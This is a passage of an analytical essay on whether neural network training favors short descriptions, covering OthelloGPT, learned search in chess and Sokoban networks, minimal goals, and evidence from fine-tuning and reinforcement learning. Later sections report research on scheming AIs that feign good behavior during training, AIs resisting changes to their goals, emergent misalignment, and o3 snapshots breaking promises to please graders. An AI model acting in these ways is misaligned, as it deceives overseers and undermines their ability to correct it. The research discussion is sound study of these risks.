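OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Participants in a 2024 research program run by Neel Nanda studied how it does this and reported interim results in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One rule they found is roughly that if someone plays on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.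 Other neurons detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the layers detected about three-quarters of the game's 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out a succinct algorithm operating alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there isn't one.

OthelloGPT's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. That is excellent, but a simple program would never make an illegal move.

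OthelloGPT's lack of an exact algorithm may be weak evidence about whether training favors short descriptions, because the obvious exact algorithm may not fit in the network. A commenter pointed out that replaying a game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, while OthelloGPT has eight layers. Another noted that the network can't start from its completed representation of the board after one move to work out the next, because at each position in the sequence it completes that representation only in its later layers. A set of imperfect rules applied in parallel may be close to the best that this architecture can do.

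According to a further comment, many local rules may not be an alternative to an algorithm. A processor running an ordinary program for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if it ran them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the test is whether a short program could generate the whole list. A short program clearly could generate the 1,036 arrangements, since they are the same few shapes repeated across the board. Rules that each misfire in their own way would be harder to generate, and nobody has worked out how much of OthelloGPT's behavior a short program would reproduce.

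In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the board. Its boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The researchers treat this as a failure to learn the underlying model of the game. It could equally be a success at compression, because a network that only has to list legal moves would waste bits by storing details of the board that don't affect them.

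### Orbits without Newton

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton's law of gravitation, which generated the data, fits on one line: the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance.

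To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance. When they instead gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

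A network that has only heuristics for forces may still have an exact method for predicting orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, as Kepler described decades before Newton's law. A network can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the earlier ones and continuing along it. This method is compact, exact for the training data, and doesn't involve computing a force.

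Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers can learn to do this. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so neighboring positions started out unrelated. Liu and colleagues found that training only partly fixed this, which makes distances hard to compute. In a simplified version of the task, they used numerical coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training. When their network was given 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the forces less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true.

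Reading a quantity from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. But the network with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So even strong pressure toward short descriptions would not have favored Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, unless the law was much shorter in the network's weights. Vafa and colleagues' network may still have used a patchwork of rules to predict orbits, but its failure with forces doesn't show that it did.

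## Do networks learn universal solvers? Running time and learned planners

A universal solver would save even more description length than exact addition, because it would replace the separate methods for all of a network's tasks. Yet nobody has found one inside a trained network. Defenders of the compression argument can easily explain this by saying that such a solver takes far too long to run. But ordinary search also takes time to run, so the same explanation could count against learned search.

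### Levin's universal search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a universal solver in 1973. It works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number or finding a path through a maze. It needs a way to check answers, but not a method for finding them.

The method runs every possible program, in rounds. In round *k* it runs each program of at most *k* bits for 2^(*k* − length) steps, so in round 10 a program of 8 bits gets 4 steps and a program of 10 bits gets one. The method checks every output and stops if the answer is right. If no program succeeds, the next round gives each of them twice as many steps. A program's share of the running time halves with each additional bit of length, and programs that never finish take up only their own share of it.

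If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, universal search will find the answer after roughly 2^*l* × *t* steps. For a program that needs 1,000 steps, the cost is:

| Length of the solution program | Its share of the running time | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 20 bits | about 1 in 1 million | 1 billion |
| 50 bits | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
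| 100 bits | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 10³³ |

The slowdown factor does not grow with the size of the problem, which makes the method impressive in theory. But at 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, the factor is already 2¹⁰⁰. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 million years to complete the last row.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, so none of this makes universal search more complex. Suppose universal search takes 4,000 bits to write, plus 400 bits per task to check answers, while an ordinary method like the maze routine takes 1,600 bits per task. Universal search is then the shorter policy for any network with four or more tasks. These figures are rough guesses, but for a network that learns thousands of tasks, they could be far off without changing the result.

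Ivan Vendrov, the critic who doubted Wentworth's premise about free parameters, gave a simpler example in August 2022. Bogosort sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Vendrov suggested that it is probably the shortest sorting program. On average it needs 3.6 million shuffles for ten items and 2.4 quintillion for twenty. An ordinary sorting routine is perhaps a line or two longer, so strictly preferring short programs would mean choosing bogosort even though it is far slower. Bogosort is also a search, since it generates candidates, checks them and returns one that passes.

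### A limit on running time

A proponent can reply that training would never select a program like this because it would never finish. Vendrov illustrates a network's limits with at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion operations in total, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Even if each operation could run one step of a candidate program, universal search would use up these operations before it reached any program longer than 32 bits, or four characters. It would get nearly every answer wrong, and the loss in fit would outweigh any saving in description length, even under full MDL.

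This is a good reply, but it only works with a hard limit on running time. Levin also proposed a softer penalty, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. For a single problem, this removes the advantage of universal search. Leaving out a 100-bit solution program saves 100 bits but multiplies the running time by 2¹⁰⁰, which adds 100 bits. The penalty for ordinary search is small, since a billion steps add only 30 bits.

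With many problems, though, universal search again has the lower total. If 1,000 problems each need their own 100-bit program, storing the programs takes 100,000 bits. Universal search takes 4,000 bits plus 100 for the slowdown, and running it 1,000 times adds only 10 more. So a mild penalty on running time still predicts a universal solver in a network with many tasks. A hard limit on running time rules it out, but that limit also applies to everything else the network computes, including ordinary search.

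Chess shows how much computation search takes. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, which gives 1.5 million sequences of four moves and 52.5 million sequences of five. If evaluating a position takes 1,000 operations, a budget of 5 billion operations covers 5 million positions. A search that examined every sequence would therefore stop after four moves, two for each side. Chess programs look much further ahead by skipping sequences that can't affect the result, but they decide which to skip based on those they have already examined. This requires sequential steps, of which Vendrov's network has 50.

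The limit therefore excludes universal search but allows a shallow or highly selective ordinary search. This answers the objection about universal solvers. But the proponent can no longer argue that search will appear just because it is short. Search must also use the available computation better than a bundle of heuristics would.

### Programmers and gradient descent

Vendrov doubted that gradient descent would usually produce search. He thought people expect search because they think like programmers, who look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly and often leave memory and running time for later. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a massively parallel computation of fixed size to get the best approximate answer. Computation used for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly. Vendrov didn't think gradient descent favored short descriptions nearly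 enough to outweigh this, if it favored them at all.

The need for loops makes search even harder for a feedforward network to learn. The commenter who noted that such a network needs new weights for every round of a loop also argued that it has to learn each round separately, because gradient descent adjusts each weight without regard for how the others are changing. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but this isn't a loop, since the applications run in parallel and can't use each other's results within a layer. A recurrent network can learn one round and repeat it, with each repetition using the result of the last.

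Wentworth replied in the comments that Vendrov had described brute force, whereas people working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed that people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, but called this reasoning "not very search-like". They disagreed partly about the meaning of "search" and partly about whether the general tricks that make search feasible are short and fit in a forward pass. Neither had evidence on the second question.

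A limit on time doesn't always favor heuristics either. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers the smallest circuit that can solve a set of tasks, which is roughly the opposite of the shortest program with unlimited time. One commenter expected the fastest program to contain no search, because it could store the answers a search would find. The reply was that some sets of tasks are too large for this. For example, a table of the minimum of every bowl-shaped function would be enormous, and it is hard to see what would beat moving downhill step by step. The commenter accepted that a table wouldn't work, but still expected very good heuristics to be faster than anything that had to learn the task as it ran.

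Vendrov made a similar exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. Heuristics have no shortcuts to use there, so search carries little or no penalty, and a preference for short descriptions could then be decisive.

### Can heuristics alone play chess?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggested that a network trained by trial and error to play chess well, without any search code around it, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Rohin Shah disputed this in the 2019 comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of that part of the paper, and Evan Hubinger replied.

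Shah thought that enough capacity and training, on the order of all the computing resources in the world, could produce a very large bundle of heuristics that played well. He pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, and said the network might already count as good without the tree search. Hubinger believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, and suspected that it was doing some search internally. He thought that heuristics can do fairly well in a diverse environment, but that adding optimization does better.

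Shah went further, claiming that heuristics were enough for arbitrary levels of performance. He also suspected that if the network was doing something like tree search, a larger one trained the same way would not be. This is nearly the opposite of the view that search appears as networks become more capable.

Another commenter offered a counterexample. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the string into 256 random-looking bits. Player 1 wins if the first bit is a 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a heuristic to use, so the only apparent way to choose well is to try the possible continuations. Shah agreed and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he said he didn't yet know how to define.

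The counterexample shows that heuristics can fail where search would succeed, but it doesn't describe a task on which a 50-layer network would learn to search. If the game always starts from an empty string, a winning strategy for player 1, if one exists, needs an answer for only 31 situations. At one bit each, these answers fit in a 31-bit lookup table, which is far shorter than any search. Starting from a random string, as the commenter also suggested, defeats the table. But SHA-256 works in 64 successive rounds, so playing out a single line of ten turns takes 640 rounds. At one round per layer, a 50-layer network could not evaluate even one candidate.

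There is now better evidence for chess itself. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had estimated the value of each legal move in those positions, which gave about 15 billion examples. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. One reason, the researchers suggested, is that people often resign lost games, while programs play on.

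When many moves were winning, the network could drift among them without finishing the game, because it carried no plan from one move to the next. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the network rated its best five as almost certain wins.

These results support Shah on how far a network can get without search code around it, but they don't show that the network is a bundle of heuristics. "Without search" in the title describes the program that runs the network, and the network's 16 layers could still do some lookahead internally. Search is a short way to encode a chess policy, as the compression argument holds. In 1982 David Horne wrote a program that uses a simple search to play chess by most of its rules, and it fits in 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits. Ruoss and colleagues' network takes about 2 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. However, Horne's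 program plays badly.

### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a different chess network, the one used by Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They studied the network without the engine's tree search. It is a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares the way a language model handles a token. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, which should remove positions that simple heuristics can handle.

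In each puzzle, Leela has to find a move that works because of what it can do after the opponent's reply. The researchers replaced the network's activations at one square with its activations at the same square in a slightly altered position. This made little difference for most squares, but for the square where Leela's *second* move would land, it often damaged the network's choice of first move. They also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. A probe, a small separate model they trained to read Leela's second move from the network's activations, was right 92% of the time in positions with a single best line.

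The swapping experiment matters more than the probe, because it shows that the network uses the information. But Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead along a line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines and picks one, which learned search requires. Because of the puzzles they chose, the results also provide little evidence about how Leela plays in quiet positions.

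In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz (2025) found that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative sequences of moves. It uses similar mechanisms at different distances, but how it looks ahead varies a lot from one position to another. A general search routine would presumably be more uniform.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek extracted the move that Leela would have chosen at each layer. Leela's play improves steadily through the network, but the middle layers sometimes find a puzzle's solution that later layers discard. The final layers tend to favor safe moves over aggressive ones, which suggests that a general principle can overrule a correct calculation.

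Leela fits the prediction in *clarifying mesa optimization* that a network will be a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, without a clean tree search. The essay compares such a network to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and so relies on heuristics built up over years of play.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on the game in 2019, by trial and error and without any planning code. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. It solved more levels when it could run for extra steps before moving, as one would expect if it was working out a plan.

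In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters that sometimes walks in circles before it starts on a difficult level. The circling gives the network more time to compute, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. In effect, it has learned to extend its running time when a level needs it. A feedforward network can't do this within a single forward pass, though a language model can get more sequential steps by writing out its reasoning.

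Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the plans themselves in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, which way the agent would later push a box from each square of the warehouse. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent had moved, and the routes became more accurate as the network ran. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. The network appears to build each route from the box and the target at the same time until the two parts meet. It also replaces routes that run into problems, which is close to generating candidates, evaluating them and selecting one.

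In a 2025 follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this process to individual weights. Some weights extend a route by one square in a given direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it. The same weights are used on every square and every pass, so the network stores only one copy of the rule for extending a route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already shown that, after some modifications, the network could solve levels much larger than the ten-by-ten grids it trained on.

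The Sokoban results therefore partly support the compression argument, since a reusable search procedure handles levels unlike the training data. This happens in a recurrent network, which needs only one set of weights to run a loop, and in a game with few shortcuts, much as Vendrov's exception would suggest. Chess differs from Sokoban in many other ways, so the comparison with Leela can't establish that recurrence explains the difference. In other settings, transformers often fail to learn search, even when researchers train them specifically to find paths through graphs.

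The Sokoban network's search is also much narrower than Wentworth's general-purpose search. The weights that extend a route encode how boxes move, and the routes start from boxes and targets. The network would have to learn new weights to plan anything else.

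## Do networks learn minimal goals?

A network that could plan for many purposes would, unlike the Sokoban network, also have to represent which purpose to pursue. If training favors short policies, that purpose might be a minimal goal, meaning one that is about as short to describe as a goal can be, and it might have little to do with what the programmers wanted.

Wentworth extended the compression argument to goals in the same 2022 comment where he dismissed bundles of heuristics. He guessed that human values ultimately come from tens of simple proxies, and that machine learning would probably produce even fewer. When someone asked whether a proxy meant a reward circuit hardwired into the brain, he said that was roughly right.

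A few dozen reward circuits can produce a person who cares about gardening, chess and a particular football club, so a short source can generate a long list of goals. One commenter used this to object that a network could generate goals as needed, just as search generates plans. It could store a generator that takes in the current situation and returns a goal to suit it. The network's goals would then vary between situations, much as they would in a bundle of heuristics.

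### Ngo's path to squiggles

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a more ambitious argument, that AIs would end up with extremely simple goals as they became more intelligent. He was reconstructing the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and did not claim to endorse the argument. The endpoint would be a squiggle maximizer, an AI that tries to fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, such as a molecule of a certain shape.

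Ngo starts from the premise that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns, and that using patterns shortens representations. A mind that recognizes a cat in a picture can store "cat" and the details that don't fit that pattern, instead of every pixel. He infers that as agents become superintelligent, they will be under strong pressure to compress their representations, however people train them.

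He then argues that the simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope. An agent can evaluate a decomposable goal by scoring many small parts separately and adding up the scores. Squiggles can be counted this way, but the success of a dinner party depends on how the guests get along. A narrow goal such as "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room, with all its edge cases. A broad physical boundary, such as everything that light from here could ever reach, is easier to specify. Ngo described arguments like this as very vague and speculative.

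The remaining step is that goals keep getting simpler. Training should resist this, because an AI that makes squiggles instead of doing its job gets less reward. But an AI that understands its situation might do its job anyway, to win people's trust and make squiggles later. Its behavior would then hardly depend on which goal it had, so pressure toward simplicity could keep shortening the goal without visibly changing what the AI does.

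Ngo sees a similar process in moral philosophy. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of a list of goods, others replace the list with preference satisfaction, and hedonic utilitarians keep only pleasure. The most extreme hedonic utilitarians would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter best produces pleasure, which Ngo regards as essentially a squiggle.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it doesn't matter whether the squiggles are small or simple. Giant mechanical clocks would be just as good an example, because his point is that the result has no value even from a very broad-minded perspective. He expected small patterns because many goals award one point per item, and smaller items allow more points. He put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at about 1 in 4, and said this could be off by one or two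 orders of magnitude. He also said it wouldn't shock him if AI goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. A failure to find minimal goals would therefore count against Ngo's argument but do little to reassure Yudkowsky.

### Shorter in a richer vocabulary

The commenter sunwillrise objected that Ngo was using "simpler" in two senses. Suppose an AI has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it then learns the concept of an even number, it can represent its goal more briefly, but the goal still covers the same five numbers.

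A goal of this kind takes 10 bits to describe, one yes or no for each of the ten numbers. If the AI later has a vocabulary of 16 named properties, it can describe the same goal as "even", which takes only 4 bits. Every choice it makes is the same as before. On this view, intelligence lets an agent describe its existing goals more briefly, but does not make it adopt goals with shorter descriptions.

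Ngo replied that goals often can't be translated exactly into a new vocabulary. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. Someone who knows the earth is round would find this goal very complicated to represent, because it requires imagining a world with different laws of physics and fake photographs from space. They would naturally adopt a similar goal that is simple in the new vocabulary, such as going into space or reaching the poles. Messy concepts can also cause goals to change. A person who values air and then learns that it is 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen has to decide whether slightly different mixtures count, and it may be simpler to value gases in general.

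This shows that learning can change goals and that simplicity can influence the change, but not that the changes eventually produce a minimal goal. Going into space is still a goal about exploration, and the would-be explorer chose it because it resembled the old goal, even though the new vocabulary surely contained shorter options.

sunwillrise also suspected that the argument "would prove too much", because it implies that human desires change more in the short term than they do. Ngo had said that his own brain often tries hard to simplify his moral goals. sunwillrise reported the opposite experience, of coming to appreciate more complexity with each gain in wisdom. Another commenter, rif a. sauros, compared species. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. A more intelligent animal may represent any particular thing more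 briefly, but it also represents many things that the simpler animal can't represent at all, so the total can grow.

These observations are about animals and people, whose goals did not come from gradient descent, so they are weak evidence about what training would do to a network. But they do count against Ngo's more general claim, which he meant to apply to intelligent agents however they arise.

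### From compression to systematicity

Ngo revised his argument in a follow-up essay. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, so even a superintelligence would store many facts it could work out from others. For example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution doesn't forget the animals in the park. The theory helps the ranger organize what they already know and predict how a new species will behave.

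He therefore replaced compression with systematicity, the degree to which a mind arranges its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which it could derive the rest. He compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. Systematicity gives much less reason to predict minimal goals, because a systematic agent could have a few general values at the top and thousands of specific ones beneath them.

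Ngo thought that networks' goals would become systematic, partly because the line between goals and beliefs is blurry, and partly because an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. Carlsmith, who made the counting argument for scheming, points out that one explanation for why training would simplify beliefs applies less readily to goals. If training favors simple functions because real patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explains why it would simplify beliefs, but there are no true goals for a network to discover (setting aside some views in moral philosophy).

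The doubt Ngo found most compelling was that AIs would resist changes to their goals. An agent whose goals changed would stop pursuing its current ones, so it generally wants to keep them and might even give up some intelligence to do so. Carlsmith noticed a related problem with the idea that an AI would behave well in training to protect a complicated goal. If the AI knows that training will simplify its goal however it behaves, it may have no reason to behave well.

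### What a shorter goal saves

A short program can contain a long goal if that goal makes the rest of the program shorter or more accurate. To behave well in training, a network whose only goal is to maximize hydrogen would have to work out, in each situation, why a polite and correct answer will eventually lead to more hydrogen. A network whose goal is to give polite and correct answers can skip this step. So the comparison has to include what it takes to get from the goal to the behavior, as well as the length of the goal.

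Carlsmith estimated the potential savings in a 2023 report on scheming. He assumed that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most a million parameters for each. A goal that took a single parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model's total.

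Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people, so its goal only has to point to that concept. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, each one can have a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one. Carlsmith calculates that this is one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity, though he expects the details to be tricky. He also thinks it isn't clear that complex concepts take longer to point to than simple ones.

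Saving 50 bits frees a negligible share of a network's capacity, but the saving may still be large in its effect, depending on how training selects policies. If each bit saved doubles the volume of parameter space that a policy fills, as in Wentworth's argument, saving 50 bits multiplies that volume by about 10¹⁵.

However, a 50-bit advantage is small, equal to about six characters of text. If the reasoning that connects hydrogen to good behavior takes more than 50 bits to encode, the policy with the minimal goal is longer overall. Carlsmith suggests that this kind of reasoning could require extra parameters. A network with general-purpose search might not need them, but it could still make mistakes. Suppose each mistake means giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, which worsens the fit by about 10 bits. Then six extra mistakes in all of training would outweigh the advantage,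 even under full MDL.

By comparison, an addition program is more than 800,000 bits shorter than a table of sums up to 300 + 300. A proponent of the compression argument can therefore expect networks to learn search without expecting them to learn minimal goals. The absence of minimal goals is thus weak evidence against the premise that training favors short descriptions.

The prediction is harder to avoid for someone who thinks that training selects very strongly for simple goals and that the path it takes doesn't matter. Carlsmith observes that such a person should expect a model to pursue hydrogen, if that happens to be the simplest long-term goal, even if it was trained only to collect gold coins. He is skeptical, and notes that most stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things forever. One could reply that whatever is prominent in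 training becomes simpler for the model to pursue, but the goal the programmers intended is also prominent in training, so it would get the same advantage.

### Broad effects from narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can't yet read a goal out of a language model and count its bits, so the evidence from trained models is indirect. Some of it comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model that is fine-tuned (trained further) on a small, narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects too.

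An obvious explanation is description length. "Give harmful answers" is shorter than "give harmful answers about code and good answers about everything else", which needs an extra condition. If training prefers the shorter rule, the harm will spread beyond code.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who found the effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. Even a single rank-1 adapter could produce it. Such an adapter is trained while the original weights stay fixed, and it adds the product of two lists of numbers to one table of those weights. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the two lists contain 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the table. So the change that causes broad misalignment can be quite short. That alone doesn't favor the explanation, since a change that caused only narrow misalignment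 might be just as short.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training schedule that would teach a model the narrow task without the broad harm. They tried 29 schedules with one model and one subject, and none improved behavior on other subjects without a worse fit to the training data. This is what one would expect if training is strongly biased toward the broad rule, whatever the reason for the bias.

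The same researchers found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The original model apparently helps determine where the harm spreads. This fits Carlsmith's picture, in which training can create a goal with few extra bits by pointing to a concept the model already has. But a short change to a model can produce a goal that is far from minimal. The goal "be the kind of assistant that harms people" takes few bits to add to a model that already understands harm and people, but a great many to specify from scratch.

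Earlier work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* suggests that different datasets also produce different kinds of bad behavior. If fine-tuning always found the single shortest harmful goal, the results would probably be more alike. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because scores change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. One critic argues that the experiments mostly show weak misalignment that crosses subjects, or strong misalignment within the fairly narrow area of giving advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of the spread as still contested.

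### Models that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning offers a better candidate for a compact goal. In this method, a model tries things, an automated grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scores highly. The goal "do what the grader rewards" covers every training task. A model with this goal is hard to distinguish from one whose goal is to help its users, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior.

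Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were the other way around. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

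| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later snapshots also followed the grader more on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the conflict was instead between what users and leadership wanted, the results changed comparatively little over training. So reinforcement learning seems to have made these models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than simply more obedient to any authority they read about.

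Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and a model can do it on some kinds of input and not others. They tested coding tasks and limit their claims to those. They also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. A network could be highly sensitive to its grader and still have many other goals, so these results don't show that o3 had a minimal goal or even a single one.

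They also leave open whether brevity contributed to the change. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates two influences on a model's eventual motivations. The first is how far a motivation leads to behavior that training reinforces. The second is how likely the motivation was to begin with, which a preference for simplicity would affect. Højmark and colleagues explain their result by the first influence. They expect more training to make models more likely to discover and rely on following the grader, because it works in many environments.

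In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking dominates after training on a diverse enough range of environments, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical framework for explaining why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

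A proponent of the compression argument would make the same prediction, since one goal that covers a thousand tasks is shorter than a thousand separate goals. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare motivations that earn the same reward in the same environments but differ in length. Varying the number of environments would not separate them, because it changes both the reward and the saving in length.

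Traits can even spread without earning any reward. Suppose answers that mention the grader are right 60% of the time and other answers 40% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers will then make mentions of the grader more common, at least at first. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated policy, in which a trait with no effect on reward becomes more or less common depending on whether it is correlated with the quality of an action. The length of the trait's shortest description plays no part in the simulation.

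Simplicity also does not single out reward as the goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training would reinforce about as strongly as possible, and gives it no special status among them.

The pattern in o3 may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for the failed replication to show which part of o3's training mattered.

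### Character training

If all of a network's behavior came from one compact goal, changing that goal should change its behavior everywhere. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

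Some training carries over better to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a method that trains models to understand the document specifying how they should behave before they receive alignment training, which improves how they generalize from that training. These results suggest that training generalizes better when it teaches reasons that apply in many situations, but a network could learn such reasons alongside many other goals.

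The narrow effects that Lindsey describes suggest many separate motives, each of which training has to change separately, though Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker could produce the same effects. Character training might teach a reward-seeker only what graders want in particular settings, without changing its preference for reward. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this in a setting where character training has failed to carry over, by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards there. If both copies still behaved the same way, a single goal of pleasing the grader would be a poor explanation.

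## What memorization shows about compression pressure

Memorization is evidence against strong pressure toward short descriptions only when the memorized content is derivable, meaning that a shorter rule could produce it. A table of sums is derivable, because a far shorter addition program can replace it. A random seven-digit phone number is incompressible, since it takes about 23 bits and no rule will produce it from fewer. Even a perfect MDL learner may therefore store phone numbers, although each one makes the learner longer to describe.

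Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, similarly distinguish arbitrary facts, which a learner can't work out from the rest of its training data, from systematic facts such as arithmetic. Many facts are partly compressible. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses the example of the year an institution began. Narrowing the year to a plausible range, such as 1500 to 2025, leaves about 500 candidates, and specifying one still takes about 9 bits.

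### A rule with random exceptions

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 questions, each with 1,024 possible answers, so that writing down one answer takes 10 bits. A 1,000-bit rule answers 9,500 of the questions correctly, and the other 500 answers are random. Marking which questions are exceptions takes about 2,864 bits and giving their answers takes 5,000, or 7,864 bits in total. A learner can store those bits in the model or leave them to be encoded with the data:

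| Policy | Description (bits) | Fit (bits) | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every answer | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Rule alone | 1,000 | 7,864 | 7,964 | 8,364 | 8,864 |
| Rule and stored exceptions | 8,864 | 0 | 886 | 4,432 | 8,864 |

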